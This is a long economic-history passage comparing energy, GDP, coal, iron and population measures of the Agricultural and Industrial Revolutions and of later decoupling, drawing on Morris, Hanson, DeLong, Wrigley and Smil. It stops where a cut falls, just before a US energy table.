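The rate of time preference is the rate at which people discount satisfaction simply because it comes later. For the United States between 1940 and 2024, the baseline figures are 6.0% a year for the first term, 1% for the second and 4.7% for the third. The result is 2.3% a year, which makes lifetime utility about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. It only roughly doubled according to conventional calculations based on consumption.

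The method is far from being a usable index. Trammell and Jones report that if the correct interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in their baseline, it declines by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, even though people gained the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone in those decades. They also note that people may demand more money to risk death for reasons unrelated to how good life is, such as a loss of belief in heaven.

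The third question is how fast life will feel as if it is changing. Trammell tentatively accepts that real GDP growth may be a reasonable proxy for this, if people give goods attention roughly in proportion to what they spend on them. Path dependence would then be less of a defect, since a society that passes through a strange intermediate stage may well feel that it has changed more than one that went directly to the same end point. The low weight of light in modern GDP would also make sense, because a household that spends less than 1% of its income on lighting would barely notice if the price halved again.

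## The Agricultural Revolution measured in energy

People in southwest Asia began the long shift from hunting and gathering to farming around 9600 BCE, more than six thousand years before anyone there recorded a price, so every figure for the growth that followed is a reconstruction. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, explains how he reconstructed this growth in units of energy. The economists Brad DeLong and Robin Hanson made the best-known GDP reconstructions.

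### How Morris built the series

Morris's measure, energy capture, covers food, fuel and raw materials. Food includes animal feed, and since a calorie of meat takes about ten calories of feed, a meat-eater is counted as using more energy than someone who lives on bread. Fuel includes wind and water power as well as wood and coal, and raw materials include whatever goes into houses, cloth, pots and metal. People can't vary the food they eat by much, because adults who average well under 2,000 kilocalories a day waste away and those who average well over 3,000 become obese. Most long-run growth in the series therefore comes from feed, fuel and materials. The simplest tropical hunter-gatherers get by on 4,000 to 5,000 kilocalories per person a day, while Americans in 2000 used 230,000.

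Morris follows only the most developed region, or "core", in the West and in the East. His Western core starts in southwest Asia, stretches to Italy under the Roman Empire and moves north and west through Europe after 1400. His Eastern core stays in China, around the Yellow and Yangzi rivers, until the nineteenth century.

He starts from six rough estimates that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971 without giving sources, and corrects them by working backwards from the best-documented periods. For the Western core in 1800, he combines fuel and population figures to get 7,000 kilocalories from fossil fuel, 6,000 from food and feed, and 25,000 from wood and other plant material. He then turns to Greece and Rome, then to the foragers of 14,000 BCE, and finally fills in the gaps.

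For the foragers, Morris reasons that food must have supplied at least 2,000 kilocalories. He allows roughly another 2,000 for everything else, since much more would have left richer remains than archaeologists find, and much less would have left poorer ones. For later millennia, he compares houses and their contents. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, excavators found the postholes of flimsy huts from about 12,000 BCE underneath a mudbrick house from about 8000 BCE. By 4500 BCE, a fairly typical house in Iraq covered 170 square metres. No formula converts such finds into calories, so Morris uses his judgement.

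His results, in kilocalories per person per day, include these:

| Date | Western core | Eastern core |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE (foragers) | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 9000 BCE | 5,500 | 4,500 |
| 5000 BCE (early farmers) | 8,000 | 6,500 |
| 3500 BCE | 11,000 | 7,500 |
| 1300 BCE | 21,500 | 16,000 |
| 100 CE (Rome and Han China) | 31,000 | 27,000 |
| 700 CE | 25,000 | 27,000 |
| 1200 CE (Song China) | 26,500 | 30,500 |
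| 1800 CE | 38,000 | 36,000 |

Morris thinks that any systematic error is probably below 20% in either direction. He admits to guessing some figures. He puts the increase between 14,000 and 10,800 BCE at 1,000 kilocalories, for example, but writes "I have no firm basis for this proposal" and allows that 500 or 2,000 is possible. He defends his margins by showing that larger errors would have odd consequences. If he raises all the Western scores in his wider social development index by 20% and lowers the Eastern ones by the same amount, imperial Rome comes out almost level with the industrial Japan of 1900. This check can rule out absurd numbers, but it relies on what historians already believe.

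Other scholars' estimates differ from Morris's by far more than 20%. Smil thinks that Americans today use 30 to 50 times as much energy as Romans did, which implies a Roman figure of 4,600 to 7,700 kilocalories. Morris's figure of 31,000 is four to seven times as high. Most of the gap comes from their estimates of fuel use. Smil allows each Roman at most 200 kilograms of wood a year, and Morris objects that Smil wrote in an earlier book that farmers in cold climates burned as much as 2.5 tonnes. Malanima (2013), in *Energy Consumption in the Roman World*, argues that energy use per head was the same in all agrarian societies from the fifth millennium BCE to the nineteenth century, a period in which Morris estimates that it grew roughly fourfold.

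Cold weather also complicates the comparison. Morris cites estimates that Neanderthals, who needed a lot of food to survive in cold climates, typically consumed close to 5,500 kilocalories a day. His figure for southwest Asia in 9000 BCE, when people there were starting to grow wheat and barley, is also 5,500. His Western core later moved from Iraq and Egypt to Britain, so part of the later rise in energy use may reflect colder winters.

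### Energy per person and energy in total

Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, Morris's Western figure rises about sixfold, so energy per person doubled every 3,800 years. Total energy use grew much faster because farming supported many more people. The table below shows this total as average power in gigawatts, calculated by multiplying Morris's Western figures by Michael Kremer's world population estimates, as given in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint of DeLong's 1998 paper. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

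| Date | World population | Kilocalories per person per day | Total (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 5,000 | 1 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | 20,000 | 48 |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 31,000 | 255 |
| 1000 CE | 265 million | 26,000 | 334 |
| 1500 CE | 425 million | 27,000 | 556 |

These totals are too high, because most people lived outside the core and, as Muehlhauser suggests, probably used less energy than people inside it. But population grew 42-fold by 1 CE, so total energy use would have grown that much even if energy per person had not risen. With Morris's figures, the total grew about 260-fold, which is eight doublings in 10,000 years, or one every 1,250 years.

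Growth before farming was far slower. Hanson uses an estimate of about 10,000 human ancestors two million years ago, and Morris thinks early humans around then each used 1,500 to 2,000 kilocalories a day. By 10,000 BCE, there were four million people using 5,000 kilocalories a day each, so total energy use had doubled about ten times, or once every 200,000 years. On these rough numbers, it grew about 160 times as fast after 10,000 BCE as before.

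### GDP and Hanson's growth modes

DeLong had no data on incomes before modern times, so he inferred them from population growth, a method he says lets us "make data up out of thin air". A population with plenty of land and food can double every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. Between 5000 BCE and 1345 CE, however, world population grew by only 0.07% a year. DeLong concludes that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

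DeLong estimates income per head by extending a pattern from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries back in time. In that period, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per head, in 1990 dollars. If population grows 0.07% a year, income is therefore about $80 above the level at which population stops growing. He follows Thomas Malthus, who argued that when farmers produced more food, their numbers grew until the gain per person was gone. On this reasoning, income per head hardly changes over thousands of years, while total GDP rises with population.

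Hanson turned this series into the most influential GDP-based account of the Agricultural Revolution. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, replaces DeLong's oldest population figures with newer ones and treats history as a sequence of "growth modes", each with its own constant doubling time. He combines the output of an old mode, x, with that of a new one, y, as

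total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two outputs simply add up. A higher value makes the switch to the faster mode more abrupt, and a value between 0 and 1 makes it more gradual. In a version of the paper from 2000, the best fit has three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

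Hanson's parameter a, which is higher for more abrupt transitions, is 2.4 for the switch to farming. He finds this abruptness plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For the switch to industry, a is 0.094, which implies a transition so gradual that the world economy was still in the middle of it when he wrote. It was doubling about every 15 years instead of every 6.3, the rate expected once the transition is complete. He forecasts that if the next growth mode speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, the economy will double every one to three weeks.

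A few transitions are limited evidence for that, and the data behind the earliest one are very sparse, with only two population estimates before 10,000 BCE. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later article by Hanson, derives the hunters' doubling time from the population's growth between 10,000 and four million people, which it assumes was fairly steady.

Archaeologists have also questioned whether farming caused the acceleration. They estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* finds that populations grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years, a rate that doubles a population in about 1,700 years. It also finds that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time. If this is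 right, both groups grew much faster than Hanson's hunters, and something they shared, such as the warmer climate after the Ice Age, may explain more of the change than farming.

The method may underestimate farmers' population growth, though. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports that farming sites held two to eight times as many people as forager sites, so the same number of dated sites could represent many more farmers than foragers. After adjusting for this difference, the study finds major population growth when farming arrived in Europe.

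### Whether the two measures agree independently

The doubling times of total energy use and total GDP both fall from around 200,000 years to around 1,000 with the Agricultural Revolution. This agreement is weak evidence because both totals depend largely on the same population estimates. Population growth accounts for more than five of the eight doublings in total energy use between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE.

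Those estimates mostly come from one book, the 1978 *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer used it for dates back to 10,000 BCE. Angus Maddison, who compiled the main alternative series of historical GDP, also drew heavily on it for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). McEvedy and Jones often inferred population sizes from their view of the local economy, so using their figures to measure economic growth is partly circular. DeLong points out that long-run population estimates mostly agree, but that this does not make them correct. One author's estimate for around 5000 BCE is an exception, at eight times everyone else's.

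Estimates of income per head are no more reliable. Rome left far more written evidence than any early farming society, but Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* traces the current figures for Rome to a 2009 paper by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen, who had a single wheat price for all of Roman Egypt in the century around 100 CE. They estimated that the average person consumed the equivalent of 680 kilograms of wheat a year. If 390 kilograms is subsistence and subsistence is worth $400, average income comes to about $700. Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* mentions a similar estimate of $600 for ancient Mesopotamia. The economic historian Gregory Clark calls Maddison's figures for the years before 1820 "fictions" in *A. Maddison*, a review for the journal Connections.

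Ancient energy figures rest on similar assumptions, and some even use prices. Morris estimates the energy in a classical Greek house by dividing its price by the price of food. A house cost 1,500 to 3,000 drachmas, and half a drachma bought 5,000 kilocalories of food, so he counts the house as 15 to 30 million kilocalories.

Morris converts several estimates of the Roman Empire's GDP into wheat and then into energy, and gets between about 4,400 and 7,600 kilocalories per person per day. Smil's energy estimate, 4,600 to 7,700, is almost identical, but they agree because both approaches start from food and add relatively little. The GDP estimates add at most 75% for everything else, and Smil adds a modest amount of fuel. Morris's own estimate adds about 400% and comes to 31,000. The estimate depends mainly on the size of this addition, whichever unit the historian uses.

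Some evidence doesn't depend on such assumptions. Shipwrecks and traces of lead pollution in ice and peat suggest that Mediterranean trade and metalworking peaked between about 100 BCE and 200 CE and then declined. Morris's series follows the same course. These records support the direction of change in his series but not its kilocalorie figures. They also provide no evidence about the first farmers, who had no smelters or merchant fleets.

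### Whether early farmers lived worse

Skeletons provide separate evidence of living standards, because children who are underfed or often ill grow into shorter adults. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. But height stayed the same or increased in some regions, including some where people took up wet-rice farming. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the general decline to a narrower diet, more frequent famine and the infections that spread in permanent settlements. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and describe a gradual recovery over 6,000 years.

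DeLong puts the average height of men in preindustrial farming societies at about 63 inches (160 centimetres), compared with 69 inches (175 centimetres) just before agriculture. He also lists damaged tooth enamel, iron deficiency and crippled backs among the farmers. The back injuries suggest hard labour, but bones can't show how many hours people worked.

Neither total energy use nor total GDP would have shown any of this, because both rise if there are ten times as many people, even if each person is shorter and sicker than before. The totals do indicate how many people an area could support and what resources they had for building or fighting, and farmers did come to outnumber foragers almost everywhere.

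The figures per person are harder to interpret. Clark has written that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BCE. Morris calls this a mistake. He accepts that population growth used up the gains in food and that early farmers ate less well, but argues that they accumulated better houses, pottery, cloth and tools. Both accounts could be true of the same village, because someone who lives on cereals in a solid mudbrick house captures more energy than a well-fed forager in a hut but isn't obviously better off. Energy capture also includes temples and palaces, which took much labour from people who may have gained little from them.

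GDP per head is no better as a measure. DeLong's formula estimates income from population growth, and farming populations grew faster than the foraging populations before them. The formula therefore puts farmers' income about $80 a year higher, although most of the skeletal evidence suggests that they were worse fed.

### How early the change would have shown

Hanson's and Morris's series both show the Agricultural Revolution, but thousands of years late. In southwest Asia, people took about 2,000 years, from 9600 to 7500 BCE, to replace wild cereals with domesticated ones. They developed the rest of ancient farming, including ploughs, manure, crop rotation and the use of animals for milk and traction, by about 4000 BCE. Hanson's farming mode does not overtake hunting until 4856 BCE, more than 2,600 years after domesticated cereals became the norm. Morris's energy per person grows slowly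 until 3500 BCE and speeds up when the first states appear.

Even with perfect statistics, people living through the Agricultural Revolution would have seen little sign of it in their lifetimes. At 0.07% a year, population and total output grow by about 4% in 60 years. In Morris's estimates, energy per person doubled between 9600 and 3500 BCE, which is less than 1% per 60-year lifetime.

Ordinary population swings would have hidden changes that small. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, note that recent forager populations often grew by 1% to 3% a year. At those rates, a band of 100 people would number in the billions within 2,000 years, so such growth must have alternated with crashes. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Scandinavia show these swings in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.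 When Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years and sampled 5,000 radiocarbon dates from it, the sample showed only the long-run average.

Some farming communities grew fast enough for people to notice. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that population in the central Mediterranean rose markedly when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked about 600 years later. But early farming populations in much of Europe later collapsed, and someone living through one of these booms could not have told it apart from the temporary booms that foragers had always had.

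## The Industrial Revolution measured in energy, coal and iron

Historians usually date Britain's Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1830. By then merchants and officials were recording coal shipments and counting blast furnaces, so the physical series involve much less guesswork than Morris's figures for early farming. They are good enough to show roughly which measures changed first, and by how much.

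### Land, coal and steam

In an article for VoxEU, the historian E. A. Wrigley argues that land limited every economy before the Industrial Revolution. He calls these economies "organic" because nearly all their energy came from plants. Food and fodder powered people and draught animals, wood supplied heat, and wind and water added a little. Plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them. An acre of wheat could not also feed sheep or grow timber, so more of one product often meant less of another. Producing metal also required land, because smelters burned charcoal, which is made from wood. Wrigley writes that if British ironmasters had still used charcoal in the mid-nineteenth century, growing the wood for it would have taken up the entire surface of Britain.

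Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all thought growth could not last, for much the same reason. As an economy grew, farmers had to bring poorer land into use or work existing land harder. Either way, extra labour and capital produced less and less, until wages and profits were both low.

Coal could supply heat without large areas of woodland because it is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years, and a mine takes up little land. England burned about 2.2 million tons of coal in 1700. Wrigley estimates that the same heat from wood would have required 2 to 3 million acres of woodland. By 1800 the equivalent was 11 million acres, about a third of England.

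At first, coal could replace wood only as a source of heat, and most easily where something separated the fire from the product, as in salt pans and dye vats. Smelting iron with coal was harder because the fuel touches the ore, and impurities in coal spoil the metal. Ironmasters needed decades of trial and error before they could smelt with coke, which is coal baked to drive off the impurities. Motion still came mostly from muscle. The steam engine turned heat into motion, so coal could then power almost any kind of production or transport. Wrigley thinks historians have focused too much on why growth began and too little on why it continued when all earlier growth had stopped.

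### Energy per head by source

The table shows Wrigley's totals for England and Wales divided by approximate populations. Energy is in gigajoules per person per year, and one gigajoule a year is about 655 kilocalories a day.

| Decade | Population (millions) | People and draught animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 3.4 | 11 | 6 | 0.2 | 2 | 19 |
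| 1650–9 | 5.6 | 10 | 4 | 0.3 | 7 | 21 |
| 1700–9 | 5.5 | 11 | 4 | 0.4 | 15 | 31 |
| 1750–9 | 6.5 | 10 | 3 | 0.6 | 22 | 36 |
| 1800–9 | 9.7 | 8 | 2 | 1.4 | 42 | 53 |
| 1850–9 | 19.0 | 6 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 89 | 97 |

Coal supplied about a tenth of all energy in the 1560s, half around 1700 and 92% in the 1850s. Energy use per head rose fivefold over the three centuries. Because the population also grew more than fivefold, total energy use rose 28-fold. Italy's mix of energy sources in the 1860s was still much like Tudor England's.

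Wrigley's firewood column seems less reliable than some of the others. Its total stays between 21,000 and 23,000 terajoules in every decade he lists from the 1560s to the 1750s, which looks more like an assumption than a record of what people burned. His overall totals are also hard to reconcile with Morris's. For the 1800s, the table gives about 35,000 kilocalories a day, close to Morris's 38,000 for the Western core in 1800. But Morris attributes only 7,000 of the 38,000 to fossil fuel, whereas coal provides about 27,500 of the English total. For the sixteenth century, Morris's figure is more than twice Wrigley's. Morris covers a larger region and counts raw materials, so their agreement on 1800 is partly luck.

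### Which series turned first

The next table compares growth in energy, iron, steam power and GDP. The iron figures come from counts of furnaces and their output, the steam figures from estimates by the historian John Kanefsky, and the GDP figures from revisions by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley. The coal and total energy figures cover England and Wales, and the rest cover Britain.

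| Series | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Overall rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1.7% (1560s–1800s) | 2.8% (1800s–1850s) | 244-fold, 1560s–1850s |
| All energy | 0.6% (1700s–1750s) | 1.6% (1750s–1800s), 2.5% (1800s–1850s) | 11-fold, 1700s–1850s |
| Pig iron | about 1.5% (1720s–1788) | 7% (1788–1806) | about 100-fold, 1720s–1852 |
| Steam horsepower | 5% (1760–1830) | 6% (1830–70) | about 400-fold, 1760–1870 |
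| GDP | 0.6% (1760–80) | 1.7% (1780–1831), 2.4% (1831–73) | about 7-fold, 1760–1873 |
| GDP per head | 0.2% (1760–1800), 0.5% (1800–30) | 2.0% (1830–70) | nearly 3-fold, 1760–1870 |

Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* notes that coal overtook firewood in England in the early seventeenth century, whereas Smil dates the worldwide crossover to the late nineteenth. The early growth in coal use came from heating rather than engines. Londoners burned so much coal from the pits near the Tyne that by 1700 shipping it took up about half the tonnage of the merchant navy.

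Coal per head doubled roughly every half-century for 300 years, with no obvious break around 1760, so its growth would not have shown when the rest of the economy was about to change. Total energy did grow faster after 1750, partly because coal had become most of the total. A fast-growing source raises the overall growth rate much more when it supplies three-quarters of all energy than when it supplies a tenth.

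Iron output began to grow rapidly in the 1780s, rising from about 68,000 tons in 1788 to about 250,000 in 1806 and 2.7 million in 1852. Steam power grew quickly throughout, but it started from almost nothing. Britain had about 5,000 steam horsepower in 1760 and 35,000 in 1800, when waterwheels still supplied more than three times as much. Steam did not match water power until around 1830. Malanima (2016), in *Energy Consumption in England and Italy*, likewise finds that energy became fully important as a source of mechanical work in England only from 1830.

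GDP per head grew the least, by about a quarter between 1760 and 1830, while iron output rose more than 20-fold. Older estimates, which Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in the 1960s, showed faster growth. Wrigley's *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* explains that they found a marked acceleration beginning in the last decades of the eighteenth century, with output per head rising faster than before despite record population growth. They estimated that income per head grew by 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830, three times the rate that Crafts later found.

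Much of the revision concerned how much weight to give each industry. Cotton and iron grew very fast, but they were a small part of British industry in 1770. Building, leather and many other trades were larger and changed slowly. An index that gives cotton and iron too much weight makes the whole economy appear to grow faster than it did. Valuing computers at 1970 prices causes the same problem. Measuring growth by iron output alone would be an extreme form of this error.

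Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson criticised Crafts and Harley's figures in the 1990s, arguing that national averages hide the transformation of regions such as Lancashire and that the records poorly capture the work of women and children and the arrival of better products. GDP per head may therefore have grown slowly because the new industries were still too small to raise the average much, or because the records missed some of what they did, and not because little was happening.

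### Early warnings and false alarms

None of these series existed at the time. Ricardo wrote in 1817 that the limits on growth were "permanent by the laws of nature", although iron output had probably more than quadrupled since the 1780s. With totals for all energy, he could have seen growth speed up about half a century before GDP per head clearly did.

An observer tracking coal and iron output could also have seen an industrial revolution where there was none. Before 1700, people used the growing supply of coal mostly to keep warm and to boil brine for salt. By Wrigley's argument, an economy that used coal only for heat would still have depended on muscle for motion. Iron output can also mislead. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that Song China made about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, roughly as much as Britain in 1796. Other historians think that is too high, but even half as much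 would match Britain in the 1780s, and China did not industrialise in the following centuries.

### Why GDP per unit of energy fell

Energy use also grew faster than GDP. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2025) uses Malanima's figures to compare the two in England and Wales. Before industrialisation, GDP was about $0.21 per kilowatt-hour of energy consumed. This fell to $0.11 and later recovered only to around $0.13. In Italy, which industrialised later, the ratio was stable.

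The figures in the growth table imply a similar decline. Between the 1750s and 1850s, energy use in England and Wales rose about eightfold and British GDP about fivefold, so GDP per unit of energy fell by more than a third. Contucci and colleagues place the low point of this ratio in the early phases of the revolution, but in Paul Warde's series for England and Wales it comes in 1883. The decline therefore lasted through much of the coal age rather than being a brief shock at the start.

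Contucci and colleagues explain it by the order in which technology and science developed. Early engine builders had no good theory of heat, and factory owners bought inefficient machines because they were profitable anyway. Early engines burned about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (the work done by one horsepower in an hour), and the best engines of the late nineteenth century burned less than one pound.

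But there were too few engines to account for the early part of the fall in GDP per unit of energy. Even if Britain's steam engines, which totalled 35,000 horsepower in 1800, had all been as wasteful as the earliest ones and had run for 3,000 hours a year, they would have burned about 2 million of the roughly 15 million tons of coal the country produced. Most of the rest went into hearths, kilns and furnaces. Open fires lose much of their heat up the chimney, and smelting takes a lot of fuel relative to the value of the iron. A shift towards cheap heat and heavy industry would have lowered GDP per unit of energy even if every device had stayed equally efficient.

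Estimating output growth from energy use would have overstated England's growth by a factor of nearly two, but would have been about right for Italy. In rich countries since 1970, it would have understated growth, because GDP per unit of energy has risen.

An engine that needs one pound of coal instead of 45 does the same work with 2% of the fuel, so in the later nineteenth century useful work from steam engines grew much faster than their coal use. Primary energy, which exaggerated the growth of output, therefore understated the growth of mechanical work.

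### Health, income, war and political freedom

Muehlhauser compares six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE to estimate how large the change was. All of them turn sharply upwards shortly after 1800, and no other event in recorded history has a comparable effect.

Before the Industrial Revolution, average life expectancy around the world probably varied by no more than about five years. By 2000 it had reached about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. In DeLong's estimates, GDP per head stayed between about $90 and $200 in 1990 prices until 1800, then rose to $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Extreme poverty, once nearly universal, came to affect only a minority of people. The share of people living in democracies was 0.69% in 1800 and rose steeply afterwards. The other two measures, energy capture and war-making capacity, come from Morris and cover only his Eastern and Western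 cores. Muehlhauser includes war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to bomb the other side of the world within hours can also deliver goods there.

The common date is partly a result of how the charts were made. Muehlhauser's source for democracy starts in 1800, so he enters zero for every earlier year. The estimates of extreme poverty start in 1820, and he draws a gently sloping line for the centuries before that, as he does for life expectancy. Any quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate also appears to bend upwards near the end of a long chart with a linear scale. The charts are strong evidence that every measure in 2000 was far outside its earlier range, but they can't establish which measure moved first.

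The measures also differ on the size of the change. World GDP per head rose more than 30-fold between 1800 and 2000. Morris's energy capture rose about sixfold, from 38,000 kilocalories a day in the Western core to 230,000 in the United States, and life expectancy roughly doubled. Someone asking whether a future technology would be "as big as the Industrial Revolution" would need to choose one of these measures to get a numerical answer.

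Energy per head is a poor guide to health. According to Malanima, people in Africa used an average of 22,000 to 23,000 kilocalories a day in 2016, only slightly more than people in England and Wales around 1700. Yet Muehlhauser quotes the finding that no country today has a lower life expectancy than the countries with the highest life expectancy had in 1800. Vaccines, clean water and knowledge of germs take little energy, and Africans in 2016 had access to them that nobody had in 1700.

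### Energy as the cause

Wrigley's argument that energy drove growth rests on more than coal and output rising together. It also implies that land should have become less important, and the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson have found evidence that it did. England's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly after 1750. In an economy still dependent on land, that should have made land scarcer and raised rents sharply, but rents stayed nearly flat. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke also found that European cities near coalfields grew faster than others, but only after 1750, when the technology to use the coal was spreading.

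Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, turn the argument into a model. Simplified, their equation for output is

Y = [aVᵠ + b(AE)ᵠ]^(1/φ), with φ = (σ−1) ÷ σ

Here V is labour and capital combined, E is energy, A measures how effectively people use that energy, and the constants a and b are weights. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and capital can replace energy. Stern and Kander estimate that σ is below 1, which means that labour and capital can't replace energy very easily.

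For illustration, let σ be 0.5, the two weights be equal and A be 1. If labour and capital are at 100 and energy is at 10, doubling labour and capital raises output by only 5%, while doubling energy raises it by 83%. If energy is at 100 and labour and capital are at 10, the effects are reversed. The same equation can therefore describe both a poor economy that can grow little without more energy and a rich one that energy hardly constrains.

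Stern and Kander fit the model to 200 years of Swedish data. The cost of energy, including food and firewood, fell from 90% of Swedish GDP or more in 1800 to about 10% in recent times. They conclude that the expansion of energy services (energy supply adjusted for its quality and for how well people use it) was the largest source of growth until the second half of the twentieth century. After that, the largest source was technology that made labour more productive.

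Energy is a reasonable stand-in for output when it accounts for nearly all of what an economy produces by value, because counting energy is then almost the same as calculating GDP. The two measures can diverge much more once energy is only a tenth of the total.

However, the model takes technological progress as given, which Stern and Kander say is more reasonable for a follower such as Sweden than for Britain, where much of the technology originated. They also report a contrary result from Jakob Madsen and colleagues, who found that, after allowing for innovation, changes in coal production had no significant effect on the growth of British labour productivity between 1700 and 1915. Stern and Kander reply that Britain needed innovation to burn more coal, so a calculation that holds innovation constant may remove part of coal's effect. They add that the calculation captures only short-run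 effects. Both replies are reasonable, but innovation remains a necessary part of the explanation.

### Prices and ideas as causes

Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* that British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning coal paid for themselves in Britain before they did anywhere else. Early steam engines used so much fuel that owners mostly ran them at coal mines, burning scraps of coal too poor to sell. As the engines improved, they became profitable in places where coal cost more.

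Allen's best evidence is a French ironworks at Le Creusot. In the 1780s, investors including the French state built modern coke furnaces there with help from English experts. The works had the technology but could not make cheap iron, because coal cost three-quarters more in France than in England, while charcoal cost less than half as much. New owners succeeded in the 1830s, after charcoal prices had risen and furnaces had improved. Allen's account of wages is weaker. Judy Stephenson found that estimates of builders' pay had included contractors' fees, and that the workers received 20% to 30% less. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, many of them women and children, earned very little before machines replaced them.

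Joel Mokyr gives ideas the main role. In *The Enlightened Economy*, he argues that the Enlightenment spread scientific methods and a belief in useful knowledge among Britain's inventors and manufacturers. Allen tested this on 79 important inventors and found that about half had links to Enlightenment science. The links were common among makers of instruments and steam engines but rare in textiles and metals. Mokyr's account also covers developments that coal prices can't explain, such as progress in navigation, farming and medicine. Crafts reviewed the two books together and regards them as compatible, since Mokyr's mainly explains the supply of inventions and Allen's the demand for them.

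In *The limiting factor*, Malanima (2020) describes a loop between energy and prices. More energy made workers more productive, higher productivity raised wages, and higher wages gave employers a reason to replace workers with machines. If that is right, the question of whether energy or wages came first has no simple answer for the period after the early nineteenth century.

### Whether an indicator has to be the cause

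The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu raises a related objection in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks talk of an "intelligence explosion" is misleading in the same way as "calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion". Physical power increased dramatically, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed and cities grew, and he thinks these changes were perhaps equally important in explaining why growth accelerated.

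The dates support him, because steam supplied little power before 1830, and British farming, finance and towns had already changed a great deal by then. But he is criticising an explanation, and a measure can be useful without explaining anything, just as GDP is useful although it doesn't cause growth. Iron output would be a good indicator of industrialisation if it always rose with the other changes, even if wages or ideas started the process and iron was only one of its products.

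The reason energy use tracked growth matters when someone applies the indicator to a new case. If Wrigley is right, the two moved together in the nineteenth century because limited energy had held growth back. An economy held back by something else, such as a shortage of skilled labour, could then grow rapidly with little extra energy, or use much more energy without growing faster. If Mokyr is right, coal was one of many things that inventive people learned to use, and the next group of inventions might not need anything like it. A historian can describe Britain in 1850 without settling this dispute, but a forecaster who expects the next revolution to show up in energy use is implicitly taking a side.

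### World energy doubling times since 1800

Outside Britain, the change came later and more gradually. Smil estimates that the world used about 20 exajoules of energy in 1800, 28 in 1850, 44 in 1900 and 103 in 1950. The first three doubling times below are based on his figures, and the last two on the Energy Institute's.

| Period | Time for world energy use to double |
|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | just over 100 years |
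| 1850–1900 | nearly 80 years |
| 1900–1950 | about 40 years |
| 1950–2025 | 29 years |
| At the 2025 growth rate | 41 years |

By the rough calculation from Morris's figures, doubling took about 1,250 years in the farming era, so growth was more than ten times as fast even in the slow first half of the nineteenth century.

The early figures are uncertain because much of the world's energy came from wood, fodder and other sources that few people recorded. Malanima (2021), in *Energy, productivity and structural growth*, notes that the standard energy databases go back to the 1960s at best. Malanima estimates that world energy use rose 3.5- to 4-fold between 1820 and 1913, doubling every 47 to 51 years. Smil's figures imply that it rose less than threefold, doubling in more than 60 years. World GDP estimates for the nineteenth century are also reconstructions, so neither measure is clearly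 more reliable for that period.

Records have been much better since 1950. On the Energy Institute's figures, world GDP has doubled about every 20 years since then, and energy use every 29. Energy use grew at its fastest rate on record between 1950 and the early 1970s, doubling in under 20 years, and has taken much longer to double since.

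## Rich economies since the 1970s: rising GDP with flat energy use

Growth in world energy use slowed after the early 1970s, especially in rich countries, whose GDP kept rising. Koomey, in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, recalls that American observers before 1973 spoke of an "ironclad link" between energy and GDP. Since then, energy intensity, the energy an economy uses per unit of real GDP, has fallen in most years. Economists call this decoupling, which is relative if energy use grows more slowly than GDP and absolute if energy use falls while GDP grows.

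### The United States, Britain and the world

The American energy figures below come from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026). A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units (Btu), or about 1.06 exajoules. The GDP column is energy use divided by energy intensity. The 2025 row is approximate and relies on EPRINC's *U.S. energy intensity 1949-2025*, which puts energy use per dollar at 30% of its 1949 level.

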